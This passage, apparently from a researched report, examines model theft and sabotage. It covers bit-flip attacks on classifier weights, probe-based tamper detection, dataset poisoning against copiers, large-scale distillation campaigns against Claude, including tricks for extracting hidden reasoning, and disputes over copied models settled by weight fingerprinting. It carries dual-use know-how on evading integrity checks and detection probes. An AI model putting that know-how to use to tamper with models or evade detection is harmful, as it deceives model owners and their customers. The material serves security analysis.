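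An attacker with full control of the machine could also choose which weights to change, rather than hammering memory at random. Rahaman and colleagues simulated something similar. Their malicious runtime extension recorded the 25 most sensitive weights during training, then reversed their signs once the model was in use. On ImageNet this reduced a ResNet-50's accuracy from 89.0 to 0.5 per cent and a VGG-16's from 85.1 to 17.8. The CIFAR-10 models fell less, from about 87 to about 57 per cent for the two ResNets, but any user would notice that too. An older method of choosing the weights, which the paper treats as a weaker alternative, lowered the VGG-16's ImageNet accuracy by only 0.4 points, but such a small drop would suit covert sabotage better because it would be harder to notice.

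Changing so few weights helps to evade integrity checks, as the researchers suggest, but only checks that measure how much of a file has changed. Any alteration changes a file's hash, so the attack would escape a hash check only if it altered the weights after the check, for example in memory.

Ghavami and colleagues looked for bit flips that make a model easier to fool but barely change its ordinary accuracy. They measured robustness by how much an input must be altered to change the model's answer, and approximated this by the gap between the model's two highest probabilities. If a plant disease classifier gives blight 0.70 and rust 0.10, a faint smudge on the image is unlikely to change the diagnosis, but it might if the probabilities are 0.41 and 0.39. In a simulation on LeNet-3, a small image classifier, flipping 30 of 493,648 bits reduced robustness by 59.9 per cent with negligible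 loss of accuracy.

Fernhill's usual accuracy test would not detect this damage, and most of its customers would not notice it. But Marlow could arrange for a reviewer to test both firms' classifiers on slightly altered photographs, and Fernhill's would do badly. The attacker would need to know the weights and flip exactly the right bits, whereas GPUHammer had a choice of eight weak bits and could not control where they were.

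### Detecting tampering in a deployed model

An owner who can read a model's weights can check them by comparing hashes. If the model runs on a customer's device or someone else's server, the owner may only be able to query it. *TamperNN* (Le Merrer and Trédan, 2019) proposed storing a secret set of probes with the original model's answers, then sending the probes to the deployed model from time to time. A different answer shows that the model has changed.

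If a given change alters the answer to each probe with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of s probes reveals it is 1 − (1 − p)ˢ. To detect the change with probability c, the owner needs

s ≥ log(1 − c) / log(1 − p).

Seven probes give a 99 per cent chance of detection if half of them react to the change, but the owner needs 459 if only one in a hundred reacts. Le Merrer and Trédan compared four kinds of probe: ordinary test images, random black-and-white patterns, test images whose answers changed when the researchers slightly disturbed the weights, and images altered to lie just across a decision boundary.

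They tested these on three small digit classifiers after changes such as fine-tuning, quantisation and watermarking. In every test, fewer than 2 per cent of ordinary test images changed label, compared with up to 86 per cent of the images near a boundary. They also tested a backdoored digit classifier, whose accuracy had fallen from 93.97 to 93.40 per cent in one version. About 5 per cent of ordinary test images revealed the backdoor, compared with 46 per cent of the random patterns. At those rates, an owner needs 86 ordinary images or 8 random patterns for a 99 per cent chance of detecting the backdoor.

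This compares well with the 46,000 images needed to detect a similar loss of accuracy between two separately tested models. An accuracy test measures a small difference between two totals, while a probe compares the model's answer with its earlier answer to the same question.

Small enough changes still escaped detection. Le Merrer and Trédan set all weights below a threshold to zero and gradually raised the threshold. One such change lowered the model's accuracy by 0.02 points, and a set of 100 probes did not detect it. A smaller one altered the weights without changing accuracy on the 10,000 test images. The sensitive probes also detected changes better than ordinary images did on five larger classifiers, with between 4 and 144 million weights, but neither kind detected the smallest change tried. A saboteur who made only such small changes would escape detection but do no useful harm.

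Two processors may round the same calculation differently, which can change the label of an input, especially one close to a decision boundary. This could cause false alarms, which the paper says cannot happen if the original model is deterministic, meaning that it always gives the same answer to the same input. Fernhill would have to test its probes on every kind of device it supports and discard any probes that got inconsistent answers. It would also need to keep the probes secret, since an operator who recognised one could answer it from a clean copy of the model. Random patterns would be easy to recognise because they look nothing like leaves.

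Like a fragile watermark, the probes don't help with sabotage during training, because Fernhill would record the damaged model's answers as correct.

Nvidia cards count corrected memory errors, and Lin and colleagues suggest that administrators watch for a sudden increase. But they warn that the counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors and may miss a block with three wrong bits. Reloading the weights from a clean file would undo a bit flip, so an owner might fix the damage by restarting the service and never learn what caused it.

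### Sabotage aimed at copiers

A developer can also use these methods against someone who copies its model or data. If Fernhill suspects that Marlow is training a student network on Fernhill's answers, it can make those answers less useful for training. The earlier leaf had probabilities of 0.980 for blight, 0.018 for rust and 0.002 for scab, and Fernhill could swap the last two. A customer would still read "blight", but Marlow's student would learn that the leaf looks more like scab than rust.

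The swap doesn't affect most customers because the top diagnosis stays correct, although a grower who checks the second most likely disease gets bad advice. The correct top diagnosis also limits the defence, because Marlow can discard the probabilities and train on the diagnoses alone. The most Fernhill can do to a suspicious thief is therefore to reduce the copy's quality to that of one trained only on labels. In the experiments described earlier, such copies were worse than those trained on probabilities, but often still usable. Defences for language models have a similar limit, because student models can also learn from text alone.

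To do more damage, Fernhill would have to give wrong diagnoses. If it did so for one request in ten, a classifier with 94.4 per cent accuracy would give customers the right diagnosis only about 85 per cent of the time. Marlow's student model might lose less accuracy than that, because scattered wrong labels have little effect when most similar leaves are labelled correctly. Fernhill could restrict the wrong answers to accounts it suspects, but then an honest laboratory that uploads 50,000 photographs would receive false diagnoses without being told. Marlow could also detect this by sending the same photographs from two accounts.

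Altering a dataset can do more harm to a copier. Some owners in the first section make their images useless for training without a secret key. One way to do this is to add the same faint pattern to every image of a disease, with a different pattern for each disease. The pattern predicts the label perfectly, so a network can reduce its loss by recognising patterns, without learning much about what the diseases look like. On new leaf images without a pattern, it can do little better than guess, which for 40 equally common diseases means an accuracy of about 2.5 per cent.

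Marlow would soon discover such a failure by testing the model on a hundred leaves of its own, though it might not know whether to blame the data or its engineers. The changes may do more harm to people with a right to the images. Every licensed customer needs the key, and a researcher who received the photographs lawfully but without the key, or without being told about the changes, would lose as much training time as a thief. If many customers hold the key, it is also likely to reach Marlow eventually.

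## How often it happens: provider reports, licence audits and surveys

Experiments show what a competitor could do to Fernhill, but not how often competitors do such things. Nobody knows the true rate, because nobody knows how many models are in use or how many of them competitors have copied, falsely claimed or sabotaged, including cases the victims never noticed. The closest available evidence, almost all of it about copying, comes from suspicious requests counted by a few large AI companies, bulk checks of the licences on public datasets and models, and surveys of engineers.

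### Counts of suspicious requests

The largest counts come from Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude language models. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, and it forbids customers to train competing models on Claude's answers without permission. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused the Chinese AI companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct over 16 million exchanges with Claude, each consisting of one request and its answer.

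In June, Anthropic told US lawmakers that operators affiliated with Alibaba, the Chinese technology and e-commerce group, had conducted 28.8 million exchanges through about 25,000 accounts. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) says the campaign ran from 22 April to 5 June. Three months later, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reported exchange counts for five companies, totalling about 190 million. The table shows all three sets of figures and the daily averages calculated from them.

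| Company | Period | Exchanges (at least) | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Weeks to months before February 2026 | 150,000 | – |
| Moonshot | Weeks to months before February 2026 | 3.4 million | – |
| MiniMax | Weeks to months before February 2026 | 13 million | – |
| Alibaba (June letter) | 22 April to 5 June 2026 | 28.8 million | 640,000 |
| Alibaba (September report) | May to July 2026 | 151 million | 1.6 million |
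| Moonshot | May to July 2026 | 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July 2026 | 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai outside China) | 17 days in June and July 2026 | 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April 2026 | 400,000 | 20,000 |

The periods covered by the two Alibaba figures overlap by 36 days, so adding the figures would count some exchanges twice. If the 28.8 million exchanges in the June letter were evenly spread, about 23 million of them also fall within the later period. The other 56 days of that period would then have averaged 2.3 million exchanges a day, more than three times the earlier rate. Either Alibaba's traffic rose steeply after 5 June, or Anthropic later recognised accounts it had missed.

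For similar reasons, the rise from 16 million to 190 million does not measure how fast the practice grew. The February and September reports cover different companies and periods, and Anthropic improved its detection between them. MiniMax had the highest count in the February report but no count in the September one, although Anthropic says that by then MiniMax was using a shell company to resell access to American models in order to collect users' conversations. SenseTime, another Chinese firm, bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude, which a count of its own requests would not include.

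SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, published by a Washington think tank in October 2026, treats the February and June figures as allegations that nobody has independently verified. Anthropic has an interest in the figures, since it cites distillation as a reason to tighten controls on advanced chip exports to China. The counts may still be right, but outsiders cannot check them without the logs, or tell how common such requests are without knowing how many requests Claude answers in total.

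### What an exchange contains

Copiers use some exchanges to clean up material they have already captured. Anthropic says that Zhipu captured Claude's reasoning, the step-by-step working before an answer, then sent it back through Claude to clean it for training. In ten days in June, 770,609 exchanges passed through this cleaning process. Anthropic attributed over 3 million exchanges to Zhipu in the same ten days and says that most of them served to clean the material. One captured answer may therefore account for several exchanges in the total.

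Part of Moonshot's campaign was closer to unauthorised resale. According to Anthropic, Moonshot forwarded some of its customers' requests to Claude and displayed the answers as if its own model, Kimi, had written them. It forwarded almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period. Moonshot saved at least some of these exchanges for training, but Anthropic does not say what share. If Marlow did the same, its app would pass each leaf photograph to Fernhill and show the farmer Fernhill's diagnosis. A fingerprint test would match the app to Fernhill's classifier almost perfectly, even though Marlow had no copy of the classifier.

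Anthropic says DeepSeek also had Claude grade responses against a list of criteria. A developer can use such grades in reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to earn higher scores, so the student model doesn't have to imitate Claude's wording. Anthropic hides Claude's full reasoning from customers to make copying harder. One company tried over 12,000 requests, each with a different trick for extracting this reasoning. Claude rejected most of them, and the company then ran a larger campaign using the tricks that had worked.

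The number of exchanges is also a poor guide to the benefit, because a small, well-chosen set can be enough to teach a particular skill. A Reuters review in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (The Straits Times, November 2026) describes how researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, had another OpenAI model translate them, and trained an Alibaba model on the resulting 10,750 examples. The smallest campaign in the table contains about 14 times as many exchanges as they had examples.

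### How providers identify the sender

Single accounts often look ordinary, so Anthropic looks for patterns across accounts. In the spring campaign that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba, each account averaged about 26 exchanges a day, which a busy programmer could easily exceed. The average was higher at the summer peak, when more than 3,500 accounts produced nearly 3 million exchanges a day, or up to about 850 per account. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning in full. One such request is unremarkable, but tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of coordinated accounts suggest that someone is collecting training data.

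Such a pattern may reveal a copier but not the company it works for. In February, Anthropic linked accounts to companies through internet addresses, technical details attached to requests, and reports from other firms that had seen the same activity. It says it traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers and that details of Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of senior staff. For MiniMax, it also compared the timing of the activity with the company's public product plans. When Anthropic released a new model during that campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

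A match with named employees would be strong evidence if Anthropic could show it to a third party. The quick switch to a new model is much weaker evidence, because many honest customers also switch on release day.

Intermediaries make attribution harder. Chinese users reach American models through resellers called transfer stations, which pass on requests and hide where they came from. Uren reports that their customers include students, professors, programmers and hobbyists, some of whom pay 70 to 90 per cent less than the official price. Resellers keep prices low partly by exploiting free sign-up credits and selling logs of their customers' conversations to model makers. According to Anthropic, one network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with unrelated ones.

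Counting every exchange from such a network would wrongly attribute some ordinary use, such as a student's homework, to a laboratory, but including only exchanges that look like distillation would miss the conversations that laboratories buy afterwards. Anthropic found that some accounts in the pools Alibaba used also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. The 24,000 accounts in the February report are therefore a better measure of the channels that copiers used than of the number of people copying.

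Provider logs show when a request arrived, which account sent it and what it requested, but usually not whether anyone trained on the reply. They can contain direct evidence of training if the copier also uses the service to build its training system. Anthropic says that SenseTime used Claude to write its distillation software and to launch and monitor training runs, which would leave such evidence. Even then, the provider could not tell from the requests alone how much the student model improved.

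### Other companies and the US government

OpenAI made a similar accusation against DeepSeek in a letter to a committee of the US House of Representatives on 12 February 2026. The News, a Pakistani newspaper, quotes OpenAI as claiming that accounts linked to DeepSeek employees had used third-party routers to conceal their origin, and that DeepSeek employees had written code to automatically collect outputs for distillation. The Taipei Times (2026) adds that OpenAI had detected new methods for evading its defences. Google published a report the same month on attempts to distil its models. Mahmood, a witness before the House committee in April, lists xAI among the companies that have made such accusations.

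These companies see different traffic, so their agreement is stronger evidence than repeated claims from one of them. However, their reports aren't fully independent, because Anthropic shares technical indicators with other AI companies and used reports from partners to support some of its own attributions.

In an April White House memo, Michael Kratsios, an adviser to the president, accused foreign companies of industrial-scale distillation. He warned that such companies could release products that seem to perform comparably on selected benchmarks at a fraction of the cost, according to a summary by ASIS International, an association of security professionals. The warning is consistent with the imitation experiments described earlier, in which student models that sounded like ChatGPT did much worse on tests of knowledge.

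The US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI went further on 8 September in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They also described distillation as the core of these companies' development strategy, which is a much stronger claim than saying the companies practise it.

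Some details of the advisory are inconsistent. It says that DeepSeek took data from a list of American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, and it dates R1 to early 2025. The list includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, released that September. The agencies may have meant the updated versions of R1 and V3 that DeepSeek issued later, but the original R1 cannot have been trained on data from every model on the list.

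The advisory also lists gpt-oss-20b among the models that Moonshot distilled. OpenAI released that model's weights under a permissive licence, so Moonshot could have used it without fraud or a breach of terms. The agencies add that Moonshot extracted "significant" data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, which came out in July 2026, weeks after Fable 5. According to Anthropic's own report, Moonshot's forwarded requests went mostly to Opus, an older line of Claude models, and Zhipu tried to copy Fable's computer security skills but gave up. The agencies may have had information that Anthropic did not publish.

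### The replies

The accused companies have said little. DeepSeek and its parent company did not immediately answer Reuters' questions about OpenAI's letter. The three companies in Anthropic's February report had not replied to Fox News when it published *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts*. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu did not immediately comment on the agencies' advisory, according to AP's *China hits back at US claims of ‘malicious’ AI distillation*.

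Alibaba did not immediately comment on the 151 million exchanges either, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). SCSP records a denial by Alibaba, but of a separate allegation about the supply of graphics processors. Silence in the first few days is not an admission, and a company may have legal reasons not to comment.

Moonshot has disputed the effect of distillation. In July it told a Chinese newspaper that Kimi K3 performed better because of original changes to the model's structure, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. Even if that is true, Moonshot could still have collected Claude's answers.

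China's Ministry of Commerce responded to the advisory the next day. The National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026) translates the statement. The ministry called the accusations baseless and described distillation as a neutral method that companies everywhere use. It accused the United States of double standards, saying that American developers' own reports show they distil Chinese models extensively. It also objected to the geographical restrictions in American companies' terms of use.

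The ministry is right that distillation by itself is not misconduct, but using fake accounts to get around a ban is different from distilling a model whose maker permits it. The ministry's statement does not address the alleged fake accounts or stolen payment cards. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, in the state-run Global Times, objects that the advisory offered no evidence. The advisory's lists of models and skills show what the agencies believe but not how they know it.

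In June, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) quoted Tian Feng, who attributed the accusation against Alibaba to anxiety about losing technological dominance. Tian is not a neutral expert, because he used to head a research institute at SenseTime, which Anthropic also accused three months later.

Many writers and artists also object that American AI companies trained their own models on books, articles and pictures without asking the people who made them. This affects how much sympathy the companies deserve, but not whether the disputed exchanges took place.

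Chinese officials have been less absolute in private. Reuters reports that at meetings in Chengdu in July they defended distillation but said they were open to acting against it when it amounted to intellectual property theft, though they made no concrete commitments. Chinese developers have since asked their industry regulator how to distinguish ordinary use of foreign models from organised collection, according to one person familiar with the discussions.

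### How much distillation contributes

A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disagreed, saying that engineering, algorithms, data and model design had also contributed. All three spoke anonymously, and none gave a measurement.

Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, Jacob Klein, told Fox News that the gains were "meaningful" and "substantial" but that the company could not quantify them exactly either. In September, Anthropic added that distillation had brought significant improvements in its own research, with fewer exchanges than the copiers collected. That shows what Anthropic could achieve with such data, but only Alibaba could run the controlled comparison needed to measure what the data did for its Qwen models.

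The Reuters review is better evidence of actual training because it draws on the developers' own documents. Reuters examined more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. In an April 2025 paper, for instance, Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to generate training material in languages other than Chinese for smaller Qwen models. The documents establish that distillation from American models has moved from university research into industry. They do not show how many Chinese developers distil American models, because Reuters looked for examples rather than sampling at random, and developers are unlikely to publish what they do through fake accounts.

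Comparisons of the two countries' best models are less informative. SCSP uses an index from the research organisation Epoch AI that combines more than 50 tests into one score. The American lead on this index fell from roughly 26 points in September 2023 to 3 in January 2025, then grew to about 9 by November 2025. According to the US agencies, the distillation campaigns began by late 2024 and continued through 2025, so the lead widened while they were under way. Distillation might still have kept it from widening further. SCSP points out that test scores cannot separate Chinese developers' own progress from gains due to distillation.

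Better defences may offer a rough test of how much a company depends on rivals' answers, since a dependent company should slow down when it loses them. In late November 2026, a Reuters report in The Business Times said Zhipu had missed the planned release date of its next flagship model, GLM-5.5. One person familiar with the matter blamed the delay partly on stronger safeguards against distillation. Another said safeguards had also slowed Moonshot, which had begun to distil models from Google and Meta instead.

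Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* reports that open-weight models, many of them Chinese, trailed the best models by an estimated three to six months in September, and that the gap for Chinese models could now grow to nine months. The United States was also restricting Chinese access to chips, so the causes are hard to separate. The reported delays suggest that American models' answers are useful to Zhipu and Moonshot, but the evidence comes from a few anonymous sources and does not show how much of either company's progress depended on those answers.

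### Licences that disappear

A competitor may not need fake accounts if the owner has already published the model or dataset. Fernhill's old classifier, for example, is free for academic use only. If a student fine-tunes it and uploads the result with a label that permits commercial use, Marlow could download that version and sell it without realising that Fernhill had forbidden this. Public websites keep these labels, so researchers can check them in large numbers.

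*The Data Provenance Initiative* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2023) traced more than 1,800 text datasets to their creators and compared the original licence terms with those shown on popular hosting sites. It reports that the sites omitted the licence for more than 70 per cent of datasets and had an error rate of over 50 per cent. A developer therefore often cannot tell from a site's label what the creator allowed.

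In *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) followed licences from datasets to models and on to applications. They covered 364,000 datasets and 1.6 million models on Hugging Face, a website for sharing them, and 140,000 software projects on GitHub, where programmers publish code. In 35.5 per cent of cases where a model passed into an application, the application's developers dropped restrictive terms by releasing the work under a permissive licence.

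The samples are far larger than those in any survey of engineers, and other researchers can repeat the checks on public data. But a dropped clause does not always mean theft. A programmer may pick a standard licence out of habit, and the missing clause may concern attribution or prohibited uses rather than commercial copying. The audit also relies on developers to say which model they used, so it misses a thief who renames a stolen model and hides its origin. It also misses closed commercial products such as Marlow's app, which do not appear on GitHub. The 35.5 per cent figure therefore measures how often openly shared work loses its licence conditions, and cannot be used to estimate how often competitors steal models.

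### What practitioners fear and report

Surveys can reach firms that publish neither their models nor their logs. Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives*, interviewed people at 28 organisations. Respondents most often chose data poisoning as the attack that would harm them most, followed by model stealing. This ranking measures expected harm, so it does not imply that poisoning happens more often than theft. Twenty-five of the 28 organisations said they lacked the right tools to secure their machine-learning systems, so they may also know little about whether they have been attacked.

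Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, surveyed 139 practitioners about the attacks they had encountered and the ones they feared. Respondents' worries included leaks of business information and unreliable decisions. People who knew about machine-learning security judged the threats differently from those who did not, so a survey's results depend partly on whom it reaches. The researchers found no feature of an organisation that predicted whether it had been exposed to threats.

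Grosse and colleagues later surveyed 271 practitioners for *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2024), comparing the conditions that academic attacks require with how companies use AI. They found that every attack they considered could apply in practice, but researchers often gave attackers more information than they would usually have. The same caution applies to many of the sabotage experiments described earlier. All three surveys predate the distillation campaigns of 2026, and engineers might rank the threats differently now.

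### Why sabotage is missing from the figures

Even an honest survey could easily miss sabotage. If a competitor had sabotaged one firm in ten, a random sample of 28 firms would still include no victims about 5 per cent of the time. If only one victim in twenty noticed the sabotage, one firm in 200 would have anything to report, and a survey of 139 firms would contain no reports about half the time. The same survey would probably also contain none if sabotage never happened, so a lack of reports is weak evidence either way.

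Provider logs and licence audits are no better suited to finding sabotage. A provider's logs record requests to a model, but a saboteur may act through a mislabelled photograph, a software extension or an insider's account. A licence audit compares terms of use and does not check whether the weights still work properly. Neither source counts false ownership claims, and respondents to a survey about attacks on AI systems may not think to mention a dishonest letter from a competitor's lawyer.

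No figures have been published on sabotage aimed at copiers, but the US agencies advise AI companies to alter their responses subtly when they suspect malicious distillation, so that copiers gain less from them. Anthropic said in February that it was developing safeguards to make Claude's outputs less useful for illicit distillation without degrading them for legitimate customers. The agencies say Chinese companies already run quality checks to detect such countermeasures.

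Nobody has published how many accounts receive altered answers or how many of those accounts belong to innocent people. The risk of altering an innocent person's answers is greatest at a transfer station, which may send a student's question and a laboratory's query to the provider through the same account.

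## Reported incidents of copying, disputed authorship and sabotage

The five cases described here, which date from 2024 to 2026, are too few to establish how often models are copied or sabotaged, but they show how people discover a copied or damaged model and what evidence they rely on. In four of them, anyone could download the weights of the model that was allegedly copied. Copying it therefore required no break-in, and the dispute was about whether a developer had passed off someone else's work as its own.

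### Llama3-V and MiniCPM

On 29 May 2024, two Stanford undergraduates, Siddharth Sharma and Aksh Garg, and a third developer announced Llama3-V, a model that handles images as well as text. According to Plagiarism Today's *Stanford University Students Accused of Plagiarizing AI Model*, they claimed it performed about as well as the leading commercial models and could be trained for under $500. A GitHub user then posted a long list of similarities between Llama3-V and MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, an open model from researchers at Tsinghua University and the Chinese start-up Model Best.

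Yicai Global reports that the two models had the same structure and configuration file. That was suspicious but not conclusive, because developers often reuse each other's code. As their names indicate, both models build on Llama 3, Meta's open language model, so they could have shared many weights even if neither team had copied the other.

Better evidence came from the Tsinghua Bamboo Slips, a collection of ancient Chinese texts. Liu Zhiyuan of Tsinghua told the news agency Xinhua that his team had scanned and annotated the slips word by word and had never published the data. Llama3-V could also read the slips and made the same mistakes as his team's model, according to his account in Shine's *Stanford AI team apologizes for plagiarizing Chinese university's model*. The slips worked like an unplanned trigger set, because an independent developer might teach a model to read ancient script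 but would be very unlikely to reproduce the errors of a model trained on private data. However, outsiders had to take the Tsinghua team's word that the data was private.

BestHub's *Plagiarism Allegations Between Stanford's Llama3‑V and China's MiniCPM‑Llama3‑V 2.5 Model*, a repost of the story, adds that the differences between the two models' weights followed a bell curve centred near zero. This would fit a copy disguised with random noise. However, weight differences between unrelated models also average about zero, so the size of the differences matters more than the shape of their distribution.

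Adding noise to a copied model is a poor way to hide its origin, as Zhang and Goldstein (2025) found in *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology*. They added noise to the embeddings of a small Qwen model, which are the lists of numbers the model uses to represent tokens. When the noise was as large as the embeddings' own typical values, the model's score on a multiple-choice test fell from 50.4 to 27.1 per cent, close to guessing, but their measure of its similarity to the original stayed at 99.8 per cent of the maximum.

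Sharma and Garg apologised on 3 June and admitted failing to credit the Chinese researchers, according to Times Higher Education's *Chinese media turns Stanford AI plagiarism into ‘propaganda’* (2024). Caixin Global (2024) reports that they apologised for not doing full due diligence. Pandaily's *Stanford AI Project Authors Apologize for Plagiarizing Chinese Large Model* quotes their statement, in which they said they had mainly helped the third developer promote the model and had not known of the Tsinghua team's work. They took responsibility and removed Llama3-V.

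### Huawei's Pangu and Alibaba's Qwen

Huawei published Pangu Pro MoE, a language model with 72 billion weights, on 30 June 2025. On 4 July, an account named HonestAGI posted *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025) on GitHub. The paper accused Huawei of building Pangu Pro MoE from Qwen2.5-14B, a smaller model whose weights Alibaba had published.

Yoon and colleagues alleged that Huawei had upcycled Qwen to make Pangu Pro MoE while claiming to have trained the model from scratch. Pangu Pro MoE is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer contains several alternative sub-networks, called experts, and uses only some of them for each token. Developers can upcycle an ordinary model into a mixture-of-experts model by copying parts of each layer to create the experts and then continuing to train it.

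Yoon and colleagues drew their evidence from the attention matrices, the weights that control how much each token influences the others. Each layer has a query, key, value and output matrix. For each matrix, they calculated the standard deviation of the weights, which measures their spread. This gave a curve for each type of matrix, with one point per layer. They rescaled every curve to the same average and spread, then calculated the correlation between the two models' curves, which is 1 for identical shapes and about 0 for unrelated ones.

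The table shows the calculation for one type of matrix in three invented models with four layers each.

| Model | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Correlation with A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 1 |
| B | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.98 |
| C | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.04 | −0.07 |

B's weights are spread about twice as widely as A's, but its curve has nearly the same shape, so the correlation is high. C's values are closer to A's in size but follow a different pattern.

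The correlations between Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B averaged 0.927 (0.867 for the query matrices, 0.928 for key, 0.939 for value and 0.973 for output). Most pairs among the twelve models that Yoon and colleagues compared scored between 0.3 and 0.7. Correlations were also high between models known to be related, such as a Qwen mixture-of-experts model and the smaller model from which Alibaba had openly upcycled it.

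There are good reasons to doubt that 0.927 proves copying. Pairs of models within the Qwen family scored from 0.4 to 0.9, so the Pangu result is far above the typical score but only slightly above the highest. Rescaling also removes much of the information that could distinguish two models. If the spread rises by the same amount at each layer in both models, say from 0.02 to 0.05 in one and from 0.06 to 0.09 in the other, the correlation is exactly 1, even if the models share no weights. Similar training methods could also produce similar curves.

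Later tests of the statistic had mixed results. Chen, Shang and Liu (2026), in *Who Built This Model?*, found that it gave high scores to models descended from the same base. But its scores for unrelated models overlapped with those for models of different sizes from the same series, which share a structure and a training method. On a benchmark that Zhang and Goldstein used, the statistic detected 99.2 per cent of related pairs and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of unrelated ones. Even at that error rate, comparing a model with 11 unrelated ones would produce at least one false match about 10 per cent of the time, if the comparisons were independent.

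Yoon and colleagues also went well beyond their evidence when they wrote that Huawei's core contributors were "probably aware of their misconduct", because comparing weights cannot show what the contributors knew. They were careless with details too, giving Pangu's training data as 13 trillion tokens in one place and 15 trillion in another.

The accusers' motives are hard to judge. The paper lists six names and declares no competing interests, but zhangxinyue (2025) reports that the accuser was unnamed and claimed to be a Korean student at the University of Costa Rica. The article also mentions a second piece of evidence, a notice in Huawei's published code that reads "Copyright 2024 The Qwen team, Alibaba Group". Open-source licences commonly require anyone who reuses code to keep such notices, so the notice shows that Huawei used some of Alibaba's code, but it doesn't show where the weights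 came from.

Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab replied on 5 July that Pangu was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models", according to Reuters' *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025). According to Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*, the lab also acknowledged using other developers' open-source code and said it had followed the relevant standards. Alibaba owns the South China Morning Post, so the newspaper's report on the dispute, *Huawei defends AI models as home-grown after whistle-blowers raise red flags*, was not disinterested.

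The GitHub analysis has since disappeared, though The Decoder reports that an archived copy survives. Bin Adil and Aamir (2026) complain in *modelDNA* that no neutral party could repeat the analysis. This seems overstated, because both models' weights were public and the calculation is simple. There was no agreed standard for how high a correlation has to be to indicate copying.

Zhang and Goldstein developed a test that distinguishes copied weights from similar training. It finds the rotation that best aligns two models' embeddings for their shared tokens, then measures how close that rotation is to a one-to-one matching of the models' coordinates. Models that start from different random weights would not be expected to line up this way. The researchers trained four small models from two sets of starting weights on two datasets, and only models with the same starting weights matched.

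The probability of a chance match is roughly at most

p = n! · exp(−c²/2),

where n is the number of coordinates in an embedding and c is the measured alignment, which can be no higher than n. The factor n! allows for having picked the best of all possible pairings. Zhang and Goldstein replaced the tokenizer of a small Qwen model, the component that splits text into tokens, and trained the model on 12 billion more tokens. With n = 896 and c = 325.9, the formula still gave a p-value of about 10⁻²⁰⁸⁰⁰. This is relevant to Pangu, which uses a different tokenizer from Qwen.

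A match of this kind is strong evidence that two models have a common origin, but it does not show which came first or whether both descend from a third. Zhang and Goldstein included Pangu Pro MoE in a comparison of 25 models and described its origin as unclear. They wrote that their method is not designed to make direct accusations. Huawei denies the accusation, and HonestAGI's correlation does not prove it.

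### Upstage's Solar Open and Zhipu's GLM

On 1 January 2026, Ko Seokhyeon, the head of the South Korean start-up Sionic AI, accused another start-up, Upstage, of deriving its Solar Open 100B model from Zhipu's GLM-4.5-Air. Upstage had submitted the model to a publicly funded programme that required developers to train their models from scratch. Ko called it "highly regrettable" that a suspected copy had been submitted to a project paid for by taxpayers, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Upstage Firmly Denies Chinese Model Plagiarism Allegations*.

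The Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled* reports that Ko's evidence was a 96.8 per cent similarity between some of the two models' normalisation layers. A normalisation layer rescales the numbers passing through a network to a common size, then multiplies each by a learned factor. These factors usually start at 1, and training leaves most of them positive.

Ko's company had compared the factors by cosine similarity, which measures whether two lists of numbers point in the same direction. For lists a and b, it is

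cos(a, b) = (a·b) / (|a| |b|).

Suppose one model's factors are (0.9, 1.1, 1.0, 1.0) and another's are (1.0, 1.0, 1.1, 0.9). The products of the corresponding factors add up to 4.00, and each list has a length of √4.02, so the cosine similarity is 4.00/4.02 = 0.995. But the models share only the fact that all their factors are near 1. Subtracting the average from each list leaves (−0.1, 0.1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0.1, −0.1), which have zero correlation.

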